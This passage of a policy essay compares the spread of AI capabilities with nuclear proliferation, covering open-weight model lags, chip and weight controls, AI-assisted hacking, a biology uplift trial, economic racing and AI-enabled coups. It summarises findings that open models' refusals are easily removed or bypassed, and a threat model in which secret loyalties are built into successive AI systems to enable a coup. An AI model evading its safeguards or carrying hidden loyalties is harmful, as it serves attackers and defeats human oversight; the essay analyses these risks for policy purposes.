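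Nobody knows the size of the residual, but it is probably not zero. Airlines screen their pilots, and there are only a few hundred thousand airline pilots in the world, yet in 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his aircraft and killed the 149 other people on board.

Bostrom's claim that civilisation would be devastated is harder to support with deaths alone. He sets the threshold at the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Reaching 15% would take about 12,000 bombs that killed 100,000 people each. He would have to assume either much larger bombs or an economic collapse as people fled the cities.

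The more people a weapon kills, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom also imagines "moderately easy nukes", which take five semi-skilled people a year to build. He thinks most cities might survive those, though groups such as al-Qaeda would become more dangerous. If the same effort could produce a germ that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

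The bombs in the thought experiment obey their owners perfectly, as real ones do, and differ only in who can make them. That difference is enough to rank terrorists and lone individuals ahead of states. States' lead in the original ranking therefore depends on scarcity, and obedience alone cannot produce it.

The danger of war between states would remain, and might grow, because a government that lost a city would often not know whether a rival or a lone citizen was responsible. Bostrom treats war as a separate problem, which he calls "safe first strike". If submarines were easy to track and launches hard to detect, each side would have a strong reason to attack first, even if only a few large states could build the weapons. Those incentives would tempt ordinary leaders, whereas "easy nukes" requires only a few people with very unusual motives.

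Seizure of power would also become a greater danger. Bostrom thinks a world where nuclear weapons were easy to make could survive only with far more effective policing, probably including constant surveillance of everyone. Such a system would give whoever ran it much of what a dictator needs.

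## What changes when a dangerous capability can be copied?

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, 81 years after the first one exploded. In AI, the best models that anyone can download are about three to seven months behind the best commercial ones. Terrorists ranked behind states as a nuclear threat largely because the weapons were scarce, so that ranking may not hold for AI if dangerous capabilities spread this fast.

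### Why did the bomb spread so slowly?

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel probably had weapons by the late 1960s, though it has never confirmed this. India first tested a device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Many people had expected many more countries to get nuclear weapons, and in 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975.

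Fissile material was a bigger obstacle to building a bomb than knowledge. Between 1964 and 1967, an American weapons laboratory had three young physicists with no weapons experience try to design a bomb from published information. They produced a credible design, but they could not have produced the fissile material. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that bombs need, and weapons designers want that share raised to about 90%. The alternative, plutonium, hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive fuel.

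Making the material also cost the most. The Manhattan Project, which built the first American nuclear bombs, spent more than 80% of its money on uranium and plutonium plants and about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

Plants that can make the uranium or plutonium for a bomb take years to build and are hard to hide, which gives other governments time to react. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes in the 1970s. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

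Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are possible only because nuclear material is physical and can be counted. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and lets IAEA inspectors check its nuclear material. In return, members get access to civilian nuclear technology. It is hard to say how much the treaty achieved by itself, because states that wanted a bomb badly enough could stay out, as India, Israel and Pakistan did, or leave, as North Korea did in 2003. Many others had little need of a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them.

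### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it over the internet. The usual measure of the spread of AI is how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow daily until someone publishes a better open model, and Kimi was 64 days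 behind when its weights came out in November.

The lag is longer for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result from its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute used 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. The leading open model of the time, GLM-5.2, matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks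 and a nearly seven-month-old one on that network. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had stayed roughly the same while open models had become much more capable.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Some developers of open models may be training them, deliberately or not, on the public questions. Closed developers also have unreleased models, so the true frontier is probably further ahead than these comparisons suggest.

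| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

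Even the longest of these lags is much shorter than the four years the Soviet Union took to copy the bomb with the help of spies inside the American project.

A lag has different consequences for war and for terrorism. In a war between states, each side needs to be ahead of the other, and six months might be decisive. A group that wants to make a dangerous germ needs a model good enough for the job, and it stays good enough however far the leaders move ahead. Against such groups, the lag is the time defenders have to prepare.

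### Why is copying so much cheaper than training?

A trained model is a large file of numbers. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion of them. At one byte each, they take up 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and downloads in about two and a half hours at a gigabit per second. Whoever copies the file does not need to know how Amazon made it, and Amazon still has the original. By contrast, a thief who steals enough uranium for one bomb can make only one bomb, and the owner has that much less uranium.

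Specialised chips are the closest thing in AI to fissile material. Training a leading model is expensive because it occupies tens of thousands of these chips for weeks or months, and very few companies can supply them. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML.

Chips are a weaker bottleneck than enriched uranium because better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result. As an invented example, if training a model able to help with a certain kind of attack cost $100 million today and the cost fell by two-thirds every year, it would cost about $1.2 million after four years and about $140,000 after six. By then, a control that had once excluded everyone except large companies would exclude hardly anyone. Enriching uranium has become cheaper too, since modern centrifuges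 use far less electricity than the wartime plants did, but that took decades, and a bomb programme still needs a state's resources.

Most groups would download a model rather than train one, and would pay only to run it. At list prices, a long attempt at AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the group's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

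The number of chips someone has still limits how much they can do with a copied model. A government with a large data centre can run a great many copies at once, while a small group may be able to afford only a few. A terrorist group that downloads a model therefore does not become as powerful as a state, but it does gain the ability to carry out tasks that need only a few copies, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out a laboratory procedure.

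### Can governments guard chips and weights as they guard uranium?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think governments can keep dangerous AI from terrorists in much the way that they have kept fissile material from them. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Between the major powers they rely mainly on the threat of sabotage. For terrorists they propose three kinds of control:

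- governments would keep track of high-end chips, stop smuggling and have manufacturers build in features that reveal a chip's location;
- developers of the most advanced models would protect the weights from theft, as governments protect other dangerous secrets;
- AI companies would detect and block malicious requests, as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who study military technology, reject the nuclear model for AI in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such input, since smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China despite American controls, Chinese firms have strong reasons to learn to make their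 own, and more efficient models need fewer chips.

Kahn and Horowitz have two further objections. One is that AI is useful throughout the economy, so companies gain by distributing it widely, whereas few people have a legitimate use for highly enriched uranium. The other is that having even one old, crude nuclear weapon makes an enormous difference to a state, while the military value of AI rises gradually with its quality, so there is no obvious line for inspectors to stop a country from crossing. They would focus on standards for particular uses, and they point to bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

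These arguments are strong against a plan to stop other states from getting AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors have the narrower aim of keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. A smuggling operation that supplies a Chinese company does not necessarily supply a doomsday cult, and China has its own reasons to keep such groups away from powerful weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a similar way when they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together at the height of their rivalry, because neither wanted more nuclear states. A government that cares only about terrorism could draw the missing line at a specific ability, such as helping an untrained person to make a pandemic virus. Testing for that is difficult but possible.

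Kahn and Horowitz also concede that controls can delay rivals, and ask what the controlling country should do with the time gained. Even a year could be valuable for defence against terrorism if governments used it to fix software and stockpile protective equipment.

A more serious problem for Hendrycks and colleagues is that all three controls lose most of their effect when a developer publishes its model's weights. Anyone can then download the weights without stealing them, and the developer can no longer see what people ask the model to do. Chip tracking would still make it harder to train a new model, but not to run a published one on rented or ordinary hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that open-weight models add to the danger, and argue that nobody should freely distribute technology that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. Enforcing that would require China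 and the United States to agree on which models their companies may publish, since companies in both countries now publish strong ones.

Weights also need much better protection than uranium does. Most known nuclear thefts involved far too little material for a bomb, so nuclear security can fail several times without giving anyone enough to build one. Controls on AI have to prevent even the first leak, because a thief who stole a model's complete weights could supply every group in the world by posting them online.

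### Whom does an obedient model obey?

The danger of an obedient model depends on who controls it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can scan conversations for signs of an attack, close accounts and have the model refuse to help a customer make nerve gas. But if a criminal downloads the weights and runs them in private, the criminal controls that copy, and a perfectly obedient model would help with the attack.

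Before publishing an open model, developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks in AISI's tests, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with open models, but AISI has no such interest and reported similar findings.

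Better methods for making AI obedient would not solve this problem and could make it worse. A method that reliably gets a model to follow its trainer also works for the next person who trains the model. That person could use it to remove the model's refusals as reliably as the original developer added them.

It is also hard to make a model refuse only the people who would misuse it. A request to find the weak points in a company's network looks the same whether it comes from the company's own security team or from a thief. A model that refused both would be useless to defenders, and refusing only the thief requires knowing who is asking. A company that hosts a model can check its users' identities, but it can't check who is running a downloaded copy.

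Some safeguards still work after a model is published. Developers can leave dangerous biology out of the training data so there is less knowledge to unlock, although a determined user could try to put it back. Cloud companies can watch for misuse on the chips they rent out. Firms that synthesise DNA can refuse dangerous orders whatever software the customer used. These measures only slow an attacker down, but an attack with many steps gives them several chances to work.

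### What did people do with these models in 2026?

The clearest evidence of misuse comes from hacking. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to the news report *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used software that lets an AI model break into systems largely by itself. Security professionals had designed these tools to test their own defences, and criminals combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most popular tool, Artex, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission.

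So far, AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC had seen no new kinds of weakness, and thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks. The tools are also easy to detect, though future ones may not be. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed and scale without changing their goals.

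*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry et al., 2026) shows one way in which speed matters. When Mozilla repairs a security flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the repaired code some time before the update reaches users. The AI model GLM-5.3 used these repairs to identify the flaws and write attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. Skilled people could already do this, but few could do it so cheaply for one version after another.

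It is still unclear how much harm will follow. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model so good at hacking that it limited access to selected defenders. GLM-5.3, released in August, was the first open model with comparable skill. That autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights, because its open equivalent had changed so little. A wave of newly disclosed flaws in widely used software followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that hackers had not brought down public infrastructure. A few months is too short to settle the question, but at least some of the alarm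 in April looks exaggerated.

The evidence on biology is different and much thinner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best language models of the time, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off.

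Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is easily explained by chance. The group with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range is 0.74 to 2.6. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

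This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists. It cannot rule out a smaller benefit, because only nine people finished the core tasks, and a trial with so few successes could easily miss a doubling of the success rate. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the trial did not test how much they help people who already have some training. Those people matter more, since Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological programmes included scientists.

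### How would copying change the expected deaths?

In the earlier worked example, nuclear war accounted for 250,000 expected deaths a year and a terrorist nuclear bomb for 1,000. To see what copying could do, suppose that AI makes 1,000 non-state groups or individuals each capable of an attack that kills 10 million people. These numbers are invented.

1. If each group has a 0.01% chance of carrying out such an attack in a given year, the chance that none of them does is 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 90.5%.
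2. The chance of at least one attack is therefore about 9.5% a year.
3. Multiplying by 10 million deaths gives about 950,000 expected deaths a year, nearly four times the figure for war.

If each group's chance is ten times lower, at 0.001%, the chance of an attack falls to about 1% a year and the expected deaths to about 100,000, which is again fewer than from war. The expected deaths are equal when each group's chance is about 1 in 40,000. Nobody can estimate the behaviour of a small group that precisely, so on these assumptions nobody can tell which danger is greater.

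| Number of capable groups | Expected deaths a year if each has a 0.001% chance | Expected deaths a year if each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 950,000 |
| 10,000 | 950,000 | 6.3 million |

The table understates the bottom right-hand figure because it counts at most one attack a year. With nuclear weapons, the world has stayed in the top row or above it, since only two groups are known to have seriously tried to get one. Because a published model can be copied, releasing one could move the world down several rows at once, even if no group became more malicious.

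However, more groups alone would not overturn the ranking. If each attack killed 100,000 people, as in the nuclear example, 1,000 groups with a 0.01% chance each would cause only about 9,500 expected deaths a year. The result depends mostly on the assumption that a small group could kill 10 million people. No non-state group has come close to that, and the deadliest terrorist attack so far, on 11 September 2001, killed about 3,000.

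A contagious germ is the most plausible way to kill millions of people. Hacking could kill people by shutting down hospitals or power grids, but probably not millions. The evidence has a gap because AI has spread fastest and most visibly as a tool for hacking, which kills few people, while the case for prioritizing non-state use rests on biology, where the only large trial found that AI gave no significant help.

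The groups' chances are also not independent. If making a pandemic virus proves too hard even with AI, all 1,000 groups will fail for the same reason. Someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that AI will make such attacks feasible should multiply the 950,000 by 0.1, which gives 95,000. At about 26%, the figure for non-state use equals the figure for war. The comparison also assumes that the danger of war stays the same, although the same technology could make war more or less likely.

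### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Copying also gives the technology to defenders, who far outnumber attackers. If better defences made every group ten times less likely to succeed, expected deaths in the example would fall from 950,000 to about 100,000, and war would again be the greater danger.

Defenders of open models think something like this will happen. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A small firm or poor country that cannot afford a closed model, or does not qualify for early access to one, can still use an open model to look for flaws in its own software.

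Defenders with early access to closed models also have a head start. Those who got access to Mythos Preview from Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues, in the few months before GLM-5.3 appeared. Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders get this opportunity each time a more capable model comes out, if the developer lets them use it first.

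Finding a flaw protects users only after somebody writes a fix and they install it. Henry Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues add that power stations and waterworks often run old software for years, sometimes because they cannot stop operating or the supplier has gone out of business. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, also expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

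In the longer run, the advantage in software could shift to defenders. A program has a limited number of serious flaws, and if its owners can find them as easily as attackers can, they can remove most of them before release. Much then depends on how quickly organisations replace old systems.

There is less hope of this in biology. A software company can send a repair to every computer at almost no cost, but a vaccine maker has to test its product, manufacture each dose and get it to a patient, while the virus copies itself. Better masks, cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks would help against any germ, including unforeseen ones. But these measures take years to put in place, and open models trail closed ones by only three to seven months.

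## What changes when the technology also does the work of the economy?

A country can do without nuclear weapons and lose almost no income, but a country without AI might fall behind its rivals in wealth and then in military strength. Governments and companies therefore have stronger reasons to race to build it. AI that can do people's jobs could also do the jobs of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, which would make it far more useful than a bomb to anyone who wanted to seize power.

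### What does it cost to go without?

Germany and Japan became two of the richest countries in the world without nuclear weapons. These weapons produce no income in peacetime, and a state that decides against them saves the cost of building and guarding them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty made that decision easier by offering access to civilian nuclear technology. About two dozen states without nuclear weapons now run nuclear power stations. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States has energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. The offer was useful, but few economies depended on it, since nuclear power supplies only about 9% of the world's electricity, roughly half its share in the mid-1990s.

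Some writers want a similar bargain for AI. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which leading states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to states that did not take part. But the AI model that brings a state economic benefit may be the same one that alarms its neighbours, whereas a reactor and a bomb are different machines, so a state can accept one and forgo the other.

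The spending is also much larger. At its wartime peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year. The United States now spends about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, on data centres and the equipment inside them, according to the economist Jason Furman (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). Van Nieuwerburgh (*Financing the AI Buildout*, 2026) expects investment of $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would be larger than the investment in America's canals, railways or electricity grid when they were built.

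The gains so far are much smaller than the spending. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the United States with and without the boom.

1. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend.
2. About three-quarters of the extra money, or 1% of GDP, bought imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP.
3. The remainder raised GDP by about 0.3%. The rise in share prices that came with the boom brought the total to about 0.6%.

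These figures measure the effect of spending on AI and leave out any gain from using it. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve, similarly finds small effects on productivity and jobs, and reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

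A country that had ignored AI until now would therefore have lost little. Restraint would mostly mean giving up future growth, which investors and governments expect but cannot yet measure. The history of industrialisation gives some support to their expectation. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, while in Russia, which industrialised late, it rose by 7%. China's share of world manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6% in 1900. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land.

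Even a modest boost to growth would matter if it lasted. An economy that grows by 3% a year for 20 years ends up 22% larger than one that grows by 2%.

The earlier model of an arms race can include this gain. In that model, a state valued the outcome at 4 if neither side built and 2 if both did. If *p* is the chance that the rival builds, holding back was worth 4 − 3*p* on average and building was worth 3 − *p*. An economic gain of *b* raises the value of building to 3 − *p* + *b*, so building is better once *p* is above (1 − *b*)/2.

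| Economic gain from building (*b*) | Building is better if the chance that the rival builds is above |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (a weapon that costs money and earns none) | 75% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 5% |

If the gain is above 1, the state builds even when it is certain that its rival won't, so reassurance, inspections and hotlines don't change its decision. As long as the gain is below 2, both sides would still do better by holding back together. Above 2, both do better by building.

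### American companies and Chinese models

American companies now use many Chinese AI models, even though their government treats China as its main rival. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China reported that companies of every size were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

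Airbnb told investigators that it runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash uses 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

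The chairmen compare this with the Chinese company Huawei. A congressional committee warned in 2012 that Huawei's equipment threatened American telephone networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, since anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product.

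The comparison is only partly convincing. Nobody in China can switch off a model that runs on Airbnb's own servers, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything. But China could withhold later versions. The chairmen, both Republicans who want a national effort to build American alternatives, report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They also fear that a model may carry hidden behaviour from its training. The companies accepted these risks, whatever their size, to save money, and no government was ever tempted to save money by using a rival's nuclear warheads.

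### One developer holds back

Governments own every nuclear weapon, but private companies own most of the leading AI models and need revenue to pay for the next ones. Anthropic tested how much such a company can hold back in November 2026, when it delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long and expensive first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and said no incident had prompted the decision.

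In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that developers need to slow down enough to steer safely. He considers a six-week delay very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic and other developers continue their research during the delay.

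Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next, a measure that Lifland expects to matter more. He estimates that keeping this wait in place the whole time AI is taking over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone it by about two months.

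Readers of a forum post about the announcement, StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argued over whether the delay set Anthropic back. One suspected that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another explained why a cautious company might refuse to stop altogether. If it thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it leads and a 60% chance if a competitor does, it will expect stopping alone to make the outcome worse. But every company can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

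South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs without harming its economy, and the world had six fewer. When an AI developer holds back, though, its competitors still release their models, and its customers can switch to them. Amodei and Lifland therefore both want rules that bind competitors too, but they disagree about how far to go. Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

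### Is it an arms race?

Most scholars in Hatz's review think competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. They prefer the term "technology race", and accept that it could include an arms race in military AI.

Scharre applies a stricter test, from the political scientist Michael Wallace. Military spending normally grows by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race two comparable rivals each increase it by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%, because they fear each other. In 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and said that armed forces are competing over which can adopt the technology best.

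In the civilian economy, the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet grew by about a third a year between 2020 and 2025, from $97 billion to more than $400 billion, and Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections of over $800 billion for 2026. That growth would easily pass Wallace's test if the money were military, but it fails because the companies are competing for customers. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* likewise argues that profit drives the leading firms, that most of their products are not weapons, and that revenue and market share are the best measures of who is ahead.

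Wallace's test is a good guide to what governments intend, but it does not reliably show how much military power they are acquiring. A state whose companies build the best models and the largest data centres could later put them to military use without having spent much on defence.

A technology race also has dangers of its own. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma with a patent race, in which the winner gains most of the reward. In this model, the race is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. Investing in safety can even increase the risk, because developers who feel safer release less mature systems sooner.

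Describing AI development as an arms race discourages caution in politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians and executives, and to some extent Chinese ones, use the idea of an arms race to resist regulation. According to Lawfare, Vice President Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

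China may not be racing in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China could feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold, much as the United States raced to close a missile gap that did not exist.

### Can outsiders tell civilian AI from military AI?

Arms control is easier when inspectors can tell which equipment is for weapons. Civilian and military nuclear technology are harder to separate than Klyman and Piliero suggest, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can go on to enrich it for bombs. But as they point out, a power station needs neither bomb-grade uranium nor plutonium extracted from spent fuel, and inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, whereas AI has nothing comparable to measure.

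In *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), Alan Hickey of OpenAI looks for such a line in the development of foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. He finds the same ambiguity at each stage.

| Stage | Civilian purpose | Possible military purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: data, algorithms and computing power | Modelling the climate | Simulating a military campaign |
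| Capabilities of the trained model | Helping doctors to diagnose patients | Sorting casualties on a battlefield |
| Systems built on the model | Planning a company's deliveries | Planning an army's supplies |
| Deployment | Use by businesses and the public | Use by a defence ministry |

Hickey thinks computing power is the most promising input to monitor. At the deployment stage, the line between civilian and military AI depends on how hard it is to convert a civilian system. An army has to test the model in military conditions and connect it to weapons, and the longer that takes, the more chance a rival has to notice. General models are easier to convert because they need less retraining for a new task.

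He builds on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's argument that a technology is hardest to monitor when its civilian and military forms look alike and both sectors use it widely. Inspectors then have to look almost everywhere, and what they see may expose military weaknesses. AI comes close to meeting both conditions.

A treaty that limited only military AI would be hard to verify, because a government that sees a rival build an enormous data centre can't tell whether it is for customer service, war planning or both. A treaty that limited all advanced AI would be easier to verify but would slow its members' economic growth.

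### Could economic value make war less likely?

The economic value that encourages states to race for AI also gives them something to lose in a war. Nuclear arsenals never created such economic ties between rivals. Furman assumes that about 90% of the extra computers in America's data centres come from abroad. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, so a war there would interrupt the boom on which American companies have staked hundreds of billions of dollars. China's AI companies also want foreign users, and they would lose many of them in a war.

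Cooperation on AI can also benefit both sides. A medicine that an American model helps to discover can cure Chinese patients. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, and notes that AI is not yet subject to the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

Trade has often failed to prevent war. Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade discourages war only while states expect the trade to continue, and that a state that fears losing vital supplies may fight to secure them. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after an American oil embargo. American limits on chip sales to China are much less severe, but they give Chinese leaders a reason not to rely on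 trade.

Uneven growth can itself be threatening. A state that expects a rival's AI to leave it permanently weaker may prefer to fight before that happens. But *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that arms races do not reliably lead to war. Whether they do depends heavily on how hostile the rivals already are and whether new weapons favour the attacker.

The claim that AI's economic value intensifies the race is therefore better supported than the claim that it makes war more or less likely. Companies and governments are already spending and deregulating to stay ahead, but the effect on war depends on which of several opposing forces proves strongest.

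### Could obedient AI help someone to seize power?

The defence minister's nuclear briefcase did not help the plotters in the Soviet coup of August 1991. They gave up after three days, when soldiers and KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament through a crowd of civilians. Nuclear weapons cannot police a city, run a ministry or replace soldiers who refuse orders. Obedient AI might be able to do all three if it controlled robots and weapons.

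Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case for this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Sufficiently capable AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose ability to refuse limits every ruler's power.
2. A head of state could insist that the replacements obey only him. Competition with other countries might rush such systems into the armed forces without proper safeguards.
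3. The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on until the armed forces were using them.
4. A few leaders might also keep the most capable AI to themselves, and have millions of copies plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the army's robots.
5. Once in power, the new rulers would have less to fear from strikes and civil disobedience, because AI could do the strikers' work.

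Military coups almost never succeed in established democracies, but elected leaders sometimes dismantle the checks on their own power. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson calls this an executive coup and gives Venezuela as the clearest example. A president who tries it today needs supporters and has to offer them some justification. The American armed forces would be especially hard to recruit because they are loyal to the constitution. Davidson thinks it might currently be legal to program military robots simply to follow the president's orders.

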